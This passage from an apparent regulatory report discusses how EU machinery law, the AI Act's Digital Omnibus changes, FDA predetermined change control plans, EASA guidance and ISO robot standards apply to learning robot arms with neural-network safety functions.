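The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so manufacturers can't be sure whether the term covers a frozen neural network used as a safety function. Intertek thinks it does, because it reads lawmakers as concerned with what a system is capable of rather than when it learned. A trained network's behaviour emerged from learning and is hard to predict, even after learning stops. This reading would cover nearly all machine learning in safety functions, including policies trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen.

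Launer and Karrasch take the opposite view in their slides. They do not apply the term to a system that is fully trained and no longer develops, or to one that can only carry out particular automated functions.

Neither Intertek nor Osborne Clarke cites an authority that settles the question. Both also have commercial interests, since Intertek sells assessments of this kind and Osborne Clarke advises machine manufacturers. Osborne Clarke's reading has some support in the regulation's wording, which refers to hazards that arise during a machine's life as its behaviour evolves, and to a learning phase of the machine itself. Neither phrase fits a network that finished learning before sale. The regulation's purpose gives Intertek some support, because one reason for putting a category on the list for compulsory outside assessment is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology,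 and freezing a network doesn't remove that uncertainty.

Batch retraining is harder to classify because each version is frozen, but a customer's robot arm behaves differently every month. The lawyers' test is whether the system still develops, and the answer depends on whether "the system" means one version or the whole series.

The dispute matters less for a manufacturer that buys a separate person-detecting device, because such devices are on a second list whether or not they learn. According to a British government memorandum in the Northern Irish Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), a manufacturer can assess a product on this list without an outside body only if it follows a harmonised standard, an officially recognised technical standard that covers the legal requirements. No such standard on AI exists yet under the Machinery Regulation,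 so a device that relies on a neural network would probably need outside assessment anyway. The second list has no entry for person detection that a manufacturer builds into its own arm. For that arm, the meaning of "self-evolving" could determine whether anyone outside the company examines the network.

Until an authority or a court settles the matter, Intertek's reading is the safer one to plan for, because a manufacturer that follows it risks only paying for an unnecessary assessment, while one that follows the other reading risks having to take its robot arms off the market.

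### Machinery and the AI Act

The EU also has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, which sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine is of a kind that requires outside assessment. This includes kinds of machine for which the manufacturer can follow a harmonised standard instead of getting the outside assessment. Under the original plan, manufacturers of such machines would have had to comply with both laws.

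In July 2026 the European Union changed this through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Most of the AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write corresponding requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must cover, among other things, risk management, training data, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that their AI systems satisfy Annex III.

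The main argument for the change is that it avoids duplicate work. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that deals with occupational risks in Europe, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. According to the Department for the Economy, businesses at meetings in Belfast had said their main concern was the complexity of following both laws. The British government also expects that few machines currently meet the high-risk conditions. If so, the change saves manufacturers little for now, but any gap in protection is also small.

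The European Trade Union Confederation, writing in Social Europe, objects that machinery is now left without equivalent AI rules until the Commission acts. It argues that standards can't fill the gap because they describe how to meet legal requirements but can't create them. In its example, a forklift's AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise the driver's colleague. The driver brakes just in time but has no record showing whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

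The part of this objection about timing is weaker than it sounds, because the same regulation postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products by a year, to 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its requirements no later than other products. Workers lost a year of protection because of the postponement, not because machinery moved to another law. If the Commission is late, machinery alone will be left without such rules.

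The confederation is more persuasive on content, since nobody can yet say how faithfully the Commission will copy the requirements. The forklift example also shows a weakness in the current Machinery Regulation. For self-evolving machines with some autonomy, manufacturers must make it possible to record data about the decisions of software-based safety systems, and keep the data for a year. But the data are recorded only so that the manufacturer can prove compliance to an authority that asks, which doesn't help a driver or a safety representative. And if frozen networks don't count as self-evolving, this duty may not apply to the forklift.

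The change also affects tests with people. European Union member states can now allow trials of high-risk AI in machinery under real conditions before it goes on sale. A state that does so must set detailed rules and notify the Commission. If the arm's person detection is high-risk, such national rules could cover the stage at which volunteers work with the arm outside the laboratory.

### Medical devices and aircraft

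American law deals with repeated updates more directly, though for medical devices and not for factory robots. Since the end of 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and installing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If an update stays within the plan, the manufacturer doesn't have to apply for approval again.

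A plan for the arm might allow monthly retraining on customers' recordings to improve its grip on new parts. The plan would leave the force limit and the safety filter unchanged, and list the tests that every version must pass. Teaching the arm to sort parts would be outside the plan and need a new application.

Under such a plan, outside reviewers assess the procedure that produces new versions instead of each version. The plan doesn't reduce the amount of testing, and it is only as good as the tests it names. The Machinery Regulation also treats planned changes differently from unplanned ones, but its definition of a substantial modification depends only on what the manufacturer foresaw or planned, not on whether anyone outside the company approved the plan. An approved plan would be a useful addition for machines that learn, particularly if it had to state when the manufacturer will withdraw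 an update.

EASA is stricter than the FDA, because a manufacturer can't use EASA's guidance to get a continually learning system approved. Its caution is understandable after the X-15 crash, and also because an aircraft can't simply stop when a monitor detects a problem. A robot arm on a bench usually can, so the same ban would be harder to justify for a factory arm that learns its payload estimate.

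### What the robot standards cover

Standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Launer and Karrasch also point out that courts often use standards to judge whether somebody was negligent.

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. One part covers the robot, and the other covers its installation and use, including most of the guidance on working beside people that used to be in ISO/TS 15066. The standard is useful for designing and testing the arm's limits on distance, speed and force, but much less useful for deciding whether an updated policy is as safe as the one it replaces.

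Standards for AI in safety functions are at an earlier stage. Beckers notes that the established standards for safety-related control systems, ISO 13849 and IEC 61508, also apply to AI, but that their methods transfer only to a limited extent. The first international document on the subject, ISO/IEC TR 5469, is a technical report from 2024 that gives information but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440 builds on it and is intended to set them.

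Robots that have to balance, such as humanoids, need their own standard because cutting the power can make them fall on somebody. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover such robots in industry. In February 2026, the standards lead at the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade association, said the standard was due in 2028. If the pump manufacturer moves its handover policy from the arm to a humanoid before then, it will have to work out for itself how the robot can stop safely while holding a casting.
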